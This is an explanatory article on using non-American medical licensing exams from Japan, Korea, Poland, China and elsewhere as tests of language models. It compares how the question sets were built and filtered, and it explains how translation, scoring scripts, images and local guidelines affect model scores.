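# Medical licensing exams from outside the United States as tests of language models

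## National medical exams and the American exam as the usual test

Doctors must pass a medical licensing exam before a state or country lets them practise. These exams consist mostly of multiple-choice questions with official answers, so marking them takes no medical judgement. This makes them popular with researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher gives the model a question with its options, the model returns a letter, and a script compares the letter with the official answer. The model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match.

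Most medical testing of language models uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Researchers have also built sets of questions from the medical exams of individual countries, including China, Taiwan, Japan, Korea, Spain, France and Poland. Models have often scored lower on these than on the American questions.

### What a question looks like, and who decides the answer

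A typical American question opens with a vignette, a short account of a patient. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He and his girlfriend use condoms, but he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The test taker must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. Chlamydia is the answer key, the option that the examiners count as correct, and the other three are distractors. Reaching the correct answer takes several steps. The white cells suggest an infection, the negative culture makes the usual bladder bacteria less likely, and the unprotected sex points to a sexually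 transmitted infection.

Other questions test recall and contain little or nothing about a patient. Jin and colleagues give "Which of the following symptoms belongs to schizophrenia?" as an example. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) reprints a Polish question from 2022 in which the candidate must name a hernia from its position among the surrounding ligaments and blood vessels.

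People decide which answers count as correct on the USMLE. Several hundred volunteers from medical schools, practices and licensing boards across the United States write and review its questions each year, according to the USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025). At least two committees review every question, and they revise or discard whatever is outdated or inconsistent with current medical practice, which in effect means current American practice. The USMLE's *Step 3* page describes the content of the last part of the exam as reflecting "generalist medical practice in the United States".

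Examiners sometimes revise their answer keys, so the accepted answers can depend on the date as well as the country. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare accepted more than one option for a question in its 2025 exam, according to its announcement of that year's results, *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025). Grzybowski and colleagues explain that Polish examiners annul questions that no longer fit current knowledge and mark them with an X in the published answer file.

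### What the exams are for

All 50 American state medical boards accept the USMLE, which dates from 1992. It has three parts, called Steps, with roughly a thousand multiple-choice questions in total. According to the USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*, students at American schools usually take Step 1 in their second year and Step 2 CK (for "clinical knowledge") in their fourth. Step 3 follows in the first year of residency, the supervised hospital training after medical school. Step 1 has about 280 questions on the basic sciences, and Step 2 CK has about 318 on supervised patient care. Step 3 takes two days and covers unsupervised practice, with about 412 questions and 13 or 14 cases in which the candidate manages a simulated patient on a computer.

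Japan's medical licensing exam is a single test of 400 questions, taken near the end of six years of medical school. Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* that most hands-on clinical work comes after the exam, when students who pass receive a licence and enter a two-year residency. Most questions have five options. Some require two or three choices, with no credit unless all are right, and about a quarter come with images. To pass in 2025, a candidate needed 160 of 200 points on a block of required questions and 221 of 300 on the rest, and could pick at most three options that the examiners mark as dangerous or unlawful. In February 2026, 9,980 people sat the exam and 91.6% passed, according to the education publisher Obunsha's summary of the ministry's figures, *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026).

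The Spanish exam is used to allocate places in specialist training, not to license doctors. Its candidates already hold a medical degree and compete on rank, according to the order for the 2025 round in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2025). The next exam, on 23 January 2027, will have 200 questions and 10 in reserve, each with four options and one right answer, according to the health ministry, the Ministerio de Sanidad (2026). Researchers sometimes call it a licensing exam, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) do in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*.

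Poland has separate exams for licensing and for specialists. The LEK, or Medical Final Examination, leads to the licence, together with a postgraduate internship. It has 200 questions with five options each, and the pass mark is 56%. Since 2022, 70% of its questions have come from a public bank of 2,870. Grzybowski and colleagues report that average marks and pass rates rose considerably after the change. The PES is for doctors who have finished training in a specialty. Its written part usually has 120 questions and a pass mark of 60%, and those who score below 70% then take an oral exam.

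A headline that a model has "passed" a country's medical exam therefore means little without details of the exam. Nine in ten Japanese students pass theirs, while a Polish exam has a pass mark of 56% and most of its questions are on the internet beforehand. Accuracy is easier to compare, but the number of answer options still matters, because blind guessing earns 25% with four options and 20% with five.

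### How MedQA became the usual test

When researchers report a model's score on the American exam, they usually mean its score on MedQA, a question set that Jin and colleagues released in 2020. Two earlier groups had worked with medical exam questions, but one released no data and the other released only 454 questions. MedQA made 61,097 questions freely available.

Jin and colleagues collected MedQA's questions from websites that carried real exam questions and mock tests. The USMLE program keeps its own material confidential and treats even reconstructing questions from memory as a violation of its rights, so it is safer to describe the English part of MedQA as USMLE-style questions than as the exam itself. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question, leaving four options.

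From the start MedQA had three parts, and the American one was the smallest:

| Part | Questions | Patient cases in a sample of 100 | Best accuracy in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,723 | 98% | 36.7% |
| Mainland China | 34,251 | 25% | 70.1% |
| Taiwan | 14,123 | 31% | 42.0% |

In 2020, systems scored lowest on the American questions. They searched medical textbooks for relevant passages and used them to choose an option. Two doctors checked the search results for 100 questions from each part. The passages held all the evidence needed for 75% of the mainland questions but only 24% of the American ones. Jin and colleagues attribute the low American score mainly to the long vignettes, which match many textbook pages weakly and none well. Much of the 33-point gap between the two countries' exams therefore came from the form of the questions, though the mainland part also had its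 own textbooks and its own Chinese models.

The Taiwanese part is less foreign to an American-trained system than it looks in Chinese script. Medical students in Taiwan use the same textbooks as American students, and the medical terms in the questions were already in English. Jin and colleagues translated the rest with Google Translate and ran their English models on the result.

Models improved quickly on the English part of MedQA, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 94.2% of it correctly in tests reported in *KorMedMCQA* (Kweon, Choi and colleagues, 2024). *KorMedMCQA* describes MedQA as the most commonly used benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) derived from medical exams. It also describes MedQA as based on the American exam, without mentioning the Chinese parts, and reports one MedQA score per model, for the English questions. The *MedQA* page in the documentation of Medplexity,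 a tool for testing models on medical questions, likewise presents the set as USMLE questions, and the tool loads only the English part. Bui and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated MedQA's American questions into Italian and Spanish.

### Why the right answer can depend on the country

A great many questions have the same correct answer in every country. Chlamydia would presumably be the correct answer to the Cancún question in Warsaw or Tokyo too. But some questions are local items, whose correct answer depends on where the patient and the doctor are.

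Exam questions depend most clearly on the country when they concern law and institutions. Kasai and colleagues mention the duties of Japan's public health centres, and a sample question in the instructions to the 2026 Japanese exam is about which official grants a medical licence (the health minister), which can't be worked out from physiology. In Poland's LEK, 10 of the 200 questions deal with bioethics and medical law, 7 with medical certification and 8 with public health. Local rules matter a lot in these subjects, which make up an eighth of the exam, though some of the questions would surely work in other countries too.

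Some clinical questions involve the law. Kasai and colleagues discuss one in which a man dying of cancer at home begs his doctor to let him die that day. In one of the answer options, the doctor agrees to help him right away, but euthanasia is illegal in Japan. The correct answer depends less on the country than it seems to, because countries that permit assisted dying generally require a second doctor's assessment first, so agreeing immediately would be wrong there too.

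Treatment guidelines also differ between countries, though less obviously. Kweon and colleagues cite acute pyelonephritis, a kidney infection, for which Korean and American guidelines differ. Grzybowski and colleagues point to a comparison of 22 guidelines on low back pain from 15 countries, which found notable differences in their recommendations. A medicine that one regulator has approved may also be unlicensed elsewhere or have a different standard dose there.

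The frequency of diseases matters too, and here the key can change with no guideline or law involved. A question about the most likely diagnosis depends on how well each disease fits the findings and on how common each disease is:

odds of X over Y = (how common X is ÷ how common Y is) × (how well X fits ÷ how well Y fits)

The same findings can favor different diagnoses depending on how common each disease is. If the findings are twice as probable in a patient with disease X as in one with disease Y, X is more likely by 2 to 1 where the diseases are equally common, but Y is more likely by 5 to 2 where Y is five times as common. Grzybowski and colleagues expect models that learn mostly from English text to carry over the disease frequencies and guidelines of English-speaking countries.

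Medical guidelines differ between countries, even though doctors everywhere can read the same studies. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Doctors have to identify the patients whose risk of a fracture is high enough to need treatment. The American guideline combines a measurement of bone density with FRAX, a calculator that estimates the risk from about ten variables. The guideline of the German-speaking countries uses a more detailed tool, based on bone density, sex, age and around 50 other variables.

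An exam question might describe a 67-year-old woman with a borderline bone density reading and an illness that only the longer German list includes, and ask whether the doctor should start a drug or measure again in two years. Counting the illness may put her above the treatment threshold, in which case the correct answer in Germany is to start the drug. FRAX leaves the illness out, so she stays below the threshold and the correct answer in the United States is to wait. A model that had learned the American rule would then get the German question wrong even if its German were perfect.

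It is unclear how often real exams contain such a question. Bui and colleagues call the differences subtle and not fundamental. A woman with very fragile bones and two earlier fractures would probably get treatment under either guideline, so the answer keys differ only for patients near the treatment threshold, and examiners have good reason to avoid those cases. Bui and colleagues attribute the differences to social and economic circumstances and to guideline writers' preferences, which is plausible. They also conclude that medicine rarely has a single correct answer, but the osteoporosis example is not enough to support such a broad claim.

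They also note that no benchmark separates questions whose answers should hold everywhere from those whose answers may vary. Swapping the American exam for the Korean or Polish one changes the language, the guidelines and laws behind the answer key, the mix of patient cases and plain recall, and the stage of training at which doctors sit the test. If a model then scores lower, it is unclear what the lower score measures.

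## Possible causes of a lower score and the comparisons that separate them

Suppose a language model answers 90% of MedQA's English questions correctly but 80% of the questions on the Korean doctors' exam. Kweon and colleagues give three reasons to expect a drop like this: the model may be weaker in Korean than in English, Korean treatment guidelines differ from American ones, and the exam covers Korean law. The differences in guidelines can cause errors in two ways, because the model may never have learned the Korean rule, or it may have learned the rule but still default to the American answer.

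Other explanations are unrelated to either country's medicine. The Korean exam may be harder, or it may include images or questions with several right answers. The scoring script may fail to parse some of the model's replies. MedQA's questions may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

The cause matters because a better script would not help a model that recommends American treatment to Korean patients. Different causes should produce different patterns of errors, so researchers can try to tell them apart.

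### What weak language, missing knowledge and American habit predict

If a model scores lower because its Korean is weak, translating the exam into English should remove the difference. The errors should also appear on every kind of question, including anatomy questions that have the same answer in every country, and they should be more common in languages with little training text.

*HealMed* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a test's language affects scores. It tested 14 models on medical tasks in six languages with plenty of training text, including Japanese and Chinese, and in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five proprietary models' accuracy differed by only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points between the two groups, and the losses relative to English were mostly in Swahili and Zulu. A strong model that drops ten points on a Japanese or Chinese exam is therefore probably losing some of those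 points for reasons other than language.

Translating a question into English does not supply missing local knowledge, such as what Japan's public health centres do. A model that lacks this knowledge should make errors mainly on the questions that require it, and those errors should be scattered across the distractors, since the model has no particular basis for choosing one wrong option over another.

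A habit of following American practice would also lower scores on local items, even after translation, but the errors should concentrate on the option that US guidelines endorse. This US-default answer is right under American practice and wrong under the local key, like waiting two years in the German osteoporosis question. If errors on five-option questions were scattered evenly, each of the four wrong options would get about a quarter of them, whereas a habit would put far more than a quarter on the US-default answer.

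### What the test itself can do to a score

If a model scores lower because the exam is harder, people should score lower on it too. Kweon and colleagues report that Korean candidates averaged 79.7% on the doctors' exam, but they give no matching figure for MedQA, and candidates in the two countries differ. A harder exam should also lower the model's score on questions that have nothing to do with Korea. A language problem would have a similar effect, and translating the exam would separate the two causes.

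Images are easier to deal with, because researchers can leave out the questions that need them. Kweon and colleagues removed nearly 1,000 questions that needed images or video and about 100 with more than one right answer. Removing them makes the comparison with MedQA fairer, but the remaining questions no longer fully represent the exam that Korean doctors take.

Scoring rules for questions with several correct answers can greatly affect a model's score. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) took questions that list several statements and offer options such as "1 and 2". They removed the options and asked models to list every true statement, with no credit for a partly right list. On Poland's LEK, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84.0% to 62.8% on the same questions. An exam with many questions in this format could therefore produce a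 20-point gap even if the medicine were no harder.

The scoring script can also lower a score. When Kweon and colleagues had models reason before answering, their script looked for the last Korean "therefore" in the reply and took a letter in round brackets from the rest of that sentence. If it found none, it recorded a blank, which counts as wrong. The prompt included worked examples in this format, so a capable model could copy it, but small models do so less reliably. Google's Gemma 2 2B, answering without written reasoning, scored 13% on the doctors' exam, where random guessing would score 20%. A score that far below chance is more likely to come from garbled replies than from poor medical knowledge.

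Lasik and colleagues found an even more extreme case in English. An earlier prompt for the Polish exams had ended with a sample reply, "Correct answer is B". They dropped the sample and restricted the models' output to the permitted answers where they could. The results for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the LEK were:

| | English version | Polish version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 2.4% | 74.4% |
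| New method | 78.5% | 75.9% |

The earlier method makes the model seem 72 points better at medicine in Polish than in English, while the new method makes it about 3 points worse. The Polish version covers some exam years that the English version lacks, but that can't explain such a large change.

Lasik and colleagues attribute the low scores to a bias toward the sample answer. But a model that always gave the sample answer, B, would get about a fifth of the questions right, so the 2.4% score looks more like a failure to read the replies. The problem depends on the model, since Qwen3.5-122B averaged about 75% across all the exams with either method.

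Scoring every reply twice, once strictly and once leniently, can show whether formatting lowered a score. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which asks questions in English and in local languages, first used a script that accepted only a letter inside a specified tag, then a more lenient one that also accepted a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is B". If the score gap between two languages shrinks under lenient scoring, part of the gap came from formatting.

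Researchers disagree about whether to discount unreadable replies. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong in Korean because it treats following Korean instructions as part of the skill. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but it mixes formatting with medical knowledge. After better extraction, fewer than 15% of any model's replies remained unreadable, and the paper concludes that they are unlikely to be the main reason models rank differently in Korean and English. However, an unreadable rate close to 15% could still explain much of a ten-point gap in accuracy.

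If contamination affects scores, a model should do better on questions that were online before its training than on new questions from the same exam. MedQA is the best-known set, so its scores are the most likely to be raised by contamination.

### Splitting the gap with a translation

Translation is the simplest way to start sorting out these causes. Write A(exam, language) for a model's accuracy on an exam in a given language. Then:

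A(US, English) − A(local, own language) = [A(US, English) − A(local, English)] + [A(local, English) − A(local, own language)]

The equation always holds, because the right-hand side subtracts the score on the translated exam and adds it back. If the model with 90% on MedQA and 80% on the Korean exam gets 83% on an English translation of the Korean exam, the ten-point gap splits into seven points between MedQA and the translation and three points between the translation and the original.

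The three points in the second bracket are the language gap, because the questions and the key are the same and only the language differs. Grzybowski and colleagues collected official English translations of the LEK, which make this calculation possible with real scores.

The seven-point difference in the first bracket is between two exams in the same language. It combines the effects of Korean law and guidelines, any tendency of the model to follow American practice, and differences in question difficulty, format and contamination. A new or better translation cannot separate these effects, because it would have the same medical content and answer key as the original.

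Many multilingual medical sets measure only the language gap. Bui and colleagues mention two that translate Spain's specialist-training exam into other languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers as the key. A model that does equally well in every language on such a set may be fluent in all of them, but it has only matched Spanish doctors' answers and could still give a French patient the wrong advice.

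The language gap reflects more than fluency, because the language of a question also hints at where the patient lives. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the choice of language changes the cultural context of a model's answer. The hint is imprecise, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. Still, translating a Korean question into English may remove a useful hint about the patient's location, and a model may also retrieve facts about Korea more easily in Korean.

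Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, measured the two effects separately, though not for medicine in particular. They tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages on general questions and on questions about a particular country. Prompts for the country questions named the country in both languages. One set might be harder than the other, so Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability (θ) and each question's difficulty (b) instead of comparing raw accuracy:

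probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In this formula, a model's ability can differ between languages, but a question's difficulty is assumed to be the same in all of them. A poor translation would violate that assumption, so native speakers checked the translations.

On general questions, models did better in English than in any of the other languages. The odds of a right answer were about 1.6 times as high in English as in Chinese, for instance, but on questions about China they were about 1.6 times as high in Chinese. For a group of languages that includes Korean and Polish, English's general advantage and the local language's advantage on questions about its country almost cancelled out, so comparing scores on the country questions alone would have shown hardly any difference from English.

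A small language gap on local items therefore doesn't prove that a model reads Korean as well as English. Calculating the gap separately for local items and for questions with the same answer everywhere is safer. Translating MedQA into Korean would also help. If the model scored five points lower in Korean than in English on the American questions, but only three points lower on the Korean ones, the two-point difference might be the benefit of asking about Korea in Korean, although translation could also degrade MedQA's long patient vignettes more.

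### Separating the causes that translation leaves mixed

To check whether difficulty explains a lower score on the Korean exam, a researcher could remove the items that depend on Korean law or guidelines and compare scores on the rest, in English, with scores on MedQA. Any gap that remains can't come from those local items. Someone would first have to label them.

A study can test for an American habit by counting how many of a model's errors are US-default answers. A quarter of the errors, the share expected if they were spread evenly over four wrong options, is too simple a baseline. Examiners write distractors to be tempting, and a treatment that is standard in another country is presumably more tempting than one that nobody uses. For a related problem, *EXCISE* (2026) used a better baseline, which was how often models chose the same wrong option without a misleading sentence written to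 favour it. Nine open models chose that option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often when the sentence was added to MedQA questions. A study of American habit needs a similar comparison, such as how often Korean candidates who get the question wrong choose the American option.

A model may also give the American answer because it has learned no other. If its training data included the American guideline on kidney infections but not the Korean one, its wrong answers would mostly be the American option, even though the problem is missing knowledge. Naming the country in the prompt should help distinguish the two causes. A model that has learned the Korean rule should switch to it when told the patient is in Korea, while a model that hasn't will probably still get the question wrong.

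Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, ran a test like this in finance. Each of their 304 questions has four options: the right answer under Islamic finance rules, the right answer under Western rules, and a wrong version of each. For example, when a customer pays a loan late, Islamic standards call for a penalty that goes to charity, while American rules allow late fees and interest.

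Without any hint, 11 of the 12 models chose an Islamic option less than 41% of the time. When the customer asked for a Shariah-compliant option, large open models chose an Islamic one 97% of the time, but 57–66% of those choices were the wrong version, which is worse than picking between the two Islamic options at random. With the hint, these models stopped defaulting to Western options, but they often didn't know which Islamic option was right. The strongest models switched to Islamic options without a comparable loss of accuracy, so their earlier Western choices were mostly due to habit rather than missing knowledge.

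A medical version could have the Korean rule, the American rule and a faulty version of each as answer options. Researchers would probably have to write many of these options themselves, because exam questions seldom include all four.

Supplying the Korean guideline along with the question is a more direct test for missing knowledge. The guideline also reveals which country the question is about, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that names Korea but omits the guideline. A higher score with the guideline would suggest that the model lacked the rule. If the score didn't improve, the result would be harder to interpret, because models don't always make good use of extra text. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that outside material did not consistently raise accuracy, and that the best source depended on the language and model size.

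| Comparison | Cause it can isolate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or model rankings on two exams | None | All the causes stay mixed |
| Same questions in English and the local language | Weaker command of the language | On local items, the language also hints at the country |
| Both exams in English, without local items | Causes unrelated to local medicine | Difficulty, format and contamination stay mixed |
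| Share of errors on the US-endorsed option | None alone; it detects US-default answers | Habit or missing local knowledge |
| Same question with and without the country named | American habit | Some models may ignore the hint |
| Country named, with and without the local guideline | Missing local knowledge | Some models may misuse the guideline |
| Same questions with a different answer format or script | Multiple-answer scoring or unreadable replies | A new prompt may change the answers too |
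| Scores with and without image questions | Images | Image questions may also be harder |
| Older and newer questions from one exam | Contamination | Difficulty may vary by year |

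## The question sets and how they were made

The way a question set was built determines which of these comparisons researchers can make. For instance, they can't use a set to study the effect of images if its makers removed the image questions.

China has the largest sets. *MLEC-QA* (Li, Zhong and Chen, 2021) collected questions from five licensing exams: clinical medicine, dentistry, public health, traditional Chinese medicine, and traditional medicine combined with Western medicine. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) introduced a set of past exams for physicians, with explanations of the answers. *Guiding Clinical Reasoning with Large Language Models via Knowledge Seeds* (2024) has a smaller set of 15,255 questions on clinical medicine, and *TCMQA* (2026) covers only traditional medicine.

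For Japan, Kasai and colleagues built IgakuQA from the doctors' exam. *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, 2025) covers ten health professions with exams from 2020 to 2024, and *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven, with exams going back to 2005. For Korea, Kweon and colleagues made KorMedMCQA, and Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026) made a companion set of image questions, *KorMedMCQA-V*. Grzybowski and colleagues assembled the Polish sets, which include the LDEK, the dentists' counterpart of the LEK. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the Vietnamese set, *VM14K*. Spain's HEAD-QA, by Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, dates from 2019.

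| Set | Source of the questions | Questions | Language | Removed or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, mainland part | Real and mock exams for doctors | 34,251 | Chinese | Removed image questions and one wrong option per question |
| MedQA, Taiwanese part | Real and mock exams for doctors | 14,123 | Chinese, with medical terms in English | Kept all four options |
| MLEC-QA | Five Chinese licensing exams, 2006–2020, and practice exercises | 136,236 | Chinese | Removed duplicates and incomplete questions; kept 1,286 with images or tables |
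| CMExam | Past Chinese physicians' exams | 68,119 | Chinese | Removed images, tables and duplicates; kept 2,169 with several answers |
| TCMQA | Practice and past exams in traditional medicine | 38,279 | Chinese | Removed questions without exactly five options |
| IgakuQA | Japanese doctors' exam, 2018–2023 | 400 a year | Japanese | Kept image questions, but as text only |
| JMed48k | Exams for 11 Japanese professions, 2005–2025 | 48,862 | Japanese | Kept images and several answers |
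| KorMedMCQA | Korean exams for doctors (2012–2024), nurses and pharmacists (2019–2024) and dentists (2020–2024) | 7,469 | Korean | Removed images, video and several answers |
| KorMedMCQA-V | Korean doctors' exam, 2012–2023 | 1,534 | Korean | Kept only image questions |
| HEAD-QA | Spanish specialist-training exams in six fields | About 6,800 | Spanish and English | Kept extra material such as images |
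| LEK | Polish doctors' licensing exam, 2008–2015 and 2021–2024 | 4,312 | Polish; 2,725 also in English | Removed images and annulled questions |
| LDEK | Polish dentists' licensing exam, same years | 4,309 | Polish; 2,726 also in English | Removed images and annulled questions |
| PES | Latest Polish specialist exam in each of 72 specialties | 8,532 | Polish | Removed images and annulled questions |
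| VM14K | Vietnamese exams, textbooks and online quizzes | 14,000 | Vietnamese | Removed duplicates; thinned out common topics |

Grzybowski and colleagues' total of 22,604 questions for Poland counts the English versions separately, and only 17,153 are in Polish. Some sets also include questions from fields other than medicine. Fewer than 2,500 of the questions in KorMedMCQA come from the doctors' exam, and HEAD-QA's six fields include psychology, biology and chemistry, according to Li and colleagues. A model's average score over a whole set can therefore differ a lot from its score on the doctors' exam.

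### Official papers and practice questions

Japan's health ministry, Korea's licensing institute and Poland's Medical Examination Center all publish past papers with the answers, so the question sets drawn from them could use the examiners' own answer keys. Xun and colleagues also preserved the cases in which the Japanese ministry accepts more than one answer.

The Chinese sets mix exam questions with other material. Li and colleagues added practice exercises from the internet, *Guiding Clinical Reasoning with Large Language Models via Knowledge Seeds* drew on reference books, and most of *TCMQA*'s questions come from practice exams and a web archive of old papers. The answer key for a practice question reflects its publisher's judgment, so when a model disagrees with the key, either the model or the publisher may be wrong. A score on such a mixture also can't be compared with the exam's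 pass mark, because no candidate ever took that combination of questions.

Language models transcribed some of the questions. For *TCMQA*, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, extracted the questions from each PDF into records with five options and an answer. The licensed practitioners who later took part in a human comparison could flag faulty questions, but only among those they saw. The final results left out the flagged questions.

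Nguyen and colleagues started with about 100,000 Vietnamese questions, which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted from text files in chunks of 100 lines. They then compared the source's answers with the models' own and sent the disagreements to medical experts, beginning with the easiest questions. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it means that experts recheck correct Vietnamese answers that the models dispute, while errors shared by the source and the models are likely to remain. The team kept 14,000 questions, spread evenly over 34 specialties so that common topics wouldn't dominate. The set covers a lot of medicine, but its mix of topics differs from that of any exam Vietnamese doctors take.

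Some published exams come with data on how people answered, a necessary baseline for testing whether models answer out of American habit. Kasai and colleagues used exam preparation books to collect the percentage of Japanese test takers who picked each option, for all but the most recent of their exams. Poland's Medical Examination Center has published every specialist candidate's answer to every question since autumn 2006, with candidates identified by code number. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* gives the share of people who answered each question correctly (71.6% on average), but that share alone doesn't show which wrong options the others chose.

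The sets also differ in how they separate training questions from test questions. Jin and colleagues split MedQA at random. CMExam also uses a random split, which puts questions from the same year in both the training and test sets. Kweon and colleagues used exams from before 2021 for training, 2021 for development and 2022–2024 for testing, and they plan to add new exams every year. Splitting by year makes it easier to look for contamination.

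### Questions written in the country and translated questions

Many medical benchmarks in other languages are translations of English ones. Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) point out in *MEDRECT* that JMedBench, a collection of 20 Japanese datasets, includes IgakuQA but consists mostly of biomedical data translated by GPT-4. A high average score on JMedBench would therefore reveal little about how well a model knows Japanese medical practice.

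Kasai and colleagues give two reasons for using only questions written in Japan. Translated questions reflect the concerns of the country they came from, so they differ from what Japanese users would ask, and in medicine they don't account for Japanese law. Translated text also differs from natural text in vocabulary and style, so a model could do well on translated Japanese and still struggle with the way Japanese doctors write, or the reverse.

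The content seems to differ between countries. Iwase and colleagues took 287 patient cases from the 2024 and 2025 Japanese exams and had a language model turn them into short clinical texts, some containing a deliberate medical error. For the English half of their test, they used similar texts that other researchers had made from MedQA. Wrong drug choices made up 28.8% of the errors in English and 8.2% in Japanese, while errors in monitoring and management made up 7.0% and 21.5%. Some of this difference must come from the different ways of inserting errors, and Iwase and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two halves.

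Poland's examination center translates the LEK and LDEK for foreign candidates, so Grzybowski and colleagues had both local content and parallel items (the same questions in two languages, with the same answer key). The specialist exams have no English versions, so the language comparison covers only the licensing exams.

Results on the Taiwanese part of MedQA are harder to interpret. If a model did better on it than on the mainland part, the cause could be its English medical terms, the American textbooks that Taiwanese students use, or the questions themselves.

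### Professions, specialties and traditional medicine

Scores on Chinese sets are harder to interpret because some of the questions test traditional medicine. In MLEC-QA, 42% of the questions come from the exams in traditional medicine or in traditional medicine combined with Western medicine, and only a quarter come from the clinical medicine exam. One sample question describes a 28-year-old woman with recurring mouth ulcers, poor sleep, yellow urine, a red tongue with a greasy coating and a rapid pulse. It asks for the main drug, and the correct answer is bamboo leaf.

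An American exam would have no such question, and American practice offers no obvious answer, so a model that gets it wrong probably lacks the knowledge. A low score on this part of MLEC-QA is therefore good evidence that a model lacks local knowledge but poor evidence that it defaults to American practice. *CMB* (2023), another large collection of Chinese exams, compared the most frequent medical word pairs in its traditional medicine questions with those in MedQA's American questions and found the two vocabularies very different.

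Choosing another Chinese set doesn't always avoid the issue. MedQA's mainland part covers only clinical medicine, according to Li and colleagues. But in CMExam, the disease patterns of traditional medicine were the largest group among the test questions that its makers could sort by disease, even though CMExam sounds like a general physicians' exam. Two papers that report accuracy on "the Chinese licensing exam" may therefore have tested models on quite different material.

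The exams also differ in level. Polish specialist exams test doctors in one field, such as cardiology, after years of training, while the LEK tests new graduates across medicine. Grzybowski and colleagues collected 180,712 specialist questions but analysed only the most recent exam in each specialty. India's MedMCQA comes from entrance exams for specialist training, so its questions, like HEAD-QA's, were written for people competing for places. FrenchMedMCQA, which Kweon and colleagues list as France's set, comes from specialist exams in pharmacy and shouldn't be used in place of French doctors' exams.

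Pass rates also vary, even among licensing exams. Li and colleagues report that about 18–22% of applicants pass one of the Chinese exams in a given year, whereas nine in ten pass in Japan. Candidates in China need five years of medical education and at least one year of assessed practice before they sit the clinical exam, so students trying it early don't explain the low pass rate.

### Law and public health

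These sets can be used to test local knowledge, since none of their filters targets questions on law or public health. The Chinese exam in clinical medicine has parts on preventive medicine and medical humanities, and the Korean questions include health regulations. In Poland, dentists answer the same 25 questions on law, certification and public health as doctors.

Questions whose answers depend on the country are hard to pick out, because even CMExam, which has the most labels, doesn't mark them. The labels in its test set cover disease group, hospital department, discipline, skill and difficulty level. GPT-4 drafted these labels, and two medical professionals checked them.

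Public health is a poor substitute for a label identifying local questions, even though health systems differ so much. One of the public health questions that Li and colleagues print asks which statistical test to use for comparing two samples, and the answer is the same in every country. A question about the dose of a drug may be filed under internal medicine and still depend on the country. A researcher who compared public health with everything else would therefore miss many local questions and include many that aren't local.

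### What the filters take away

Removing image questions is the most common filter, and its effect varies enormously. Choi and colleagues rebuilt two recent Korean doctors' exams by putting the image questions back beside the text questions in KorMedMCQA:

| Korean doctors' exam | Text questions | Image questions | Share with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 134 | 147 | 52% |
| 2023 | 150 | 157 | 51% |

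A model that takes the text-only version sits less than half of the exam. The missing questions include many X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and clinical photographs. Choi and colleagues recovered 1,534 image questions from the doctors' exams alone, so the figure of nearly 1,000 that Kweon and colleagues gave for all four professions looks too low, or it counts something narrower. The rebuilt exams are still incomplete because Choi and colleagues left out unreleased questions and a question type with 8 to 10 answer options.

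In Poland, the same rule and annulments together removed only 88 of the LEK's 4,400 questions, or 2%. The share of questions with images also varies by profession, but not in the same way in every country. Fewer than 5% of the Korean dentists' questions have images, compared with 43.8% in the recent Japanese dentists' exams that Xun and colleagues used for testing. For Japanese nurses, the figure is 4.3%.

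The filter changes the balance of the questions. Questions about health law presumably seldom come with an X-ray. If 28 of the 281 questions in the rebuilt 2022 Korean exam were about law and all 28 were text only, they would make up 10% of the whole exam but 21% of the filtered version. Errors about Korean regulations would then count about twice as much in the model's score as in a real candidate's. This could explain some of the gap between MedQA and KorMedMCQA, though nobody seems to have measured it.

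Filtering out image questions can also inflate a model's score. On the Japanese dentists' exam, GPT-5 answered 92.9% of the text questions correctly but 69.3% of the image questions. Weighting the two by their share of the exam gives about 83%, so the text-only score overstates the overall score by about ten points. On the nurses' exam, the same calculation changes GPT-5's score by less than a point. Text and image questions may differ in difficulty for reasons other than the images, but the cause doesn't matter when estimating how the model would do on the actual exam.

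Kasai and colleagues kept the image questions in IgakuQA, about a quarter of the total, but gave the models only the text, which leaves some of these questions impossible to answer reliably. This probably lowers overall scores on the doctors' exam only slightly. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from that exam's image questions, proprietary models scored 5.7 points lower on those questions on average. If a quarter of the exam's questions have images, the overall score falls by about 1.4 points. On the image questions in the exam for public health nurses, the same models lost 39.8 points, but this result seems to be based on only 36 questions, since the models' scores on them are all multiples of 1/36.

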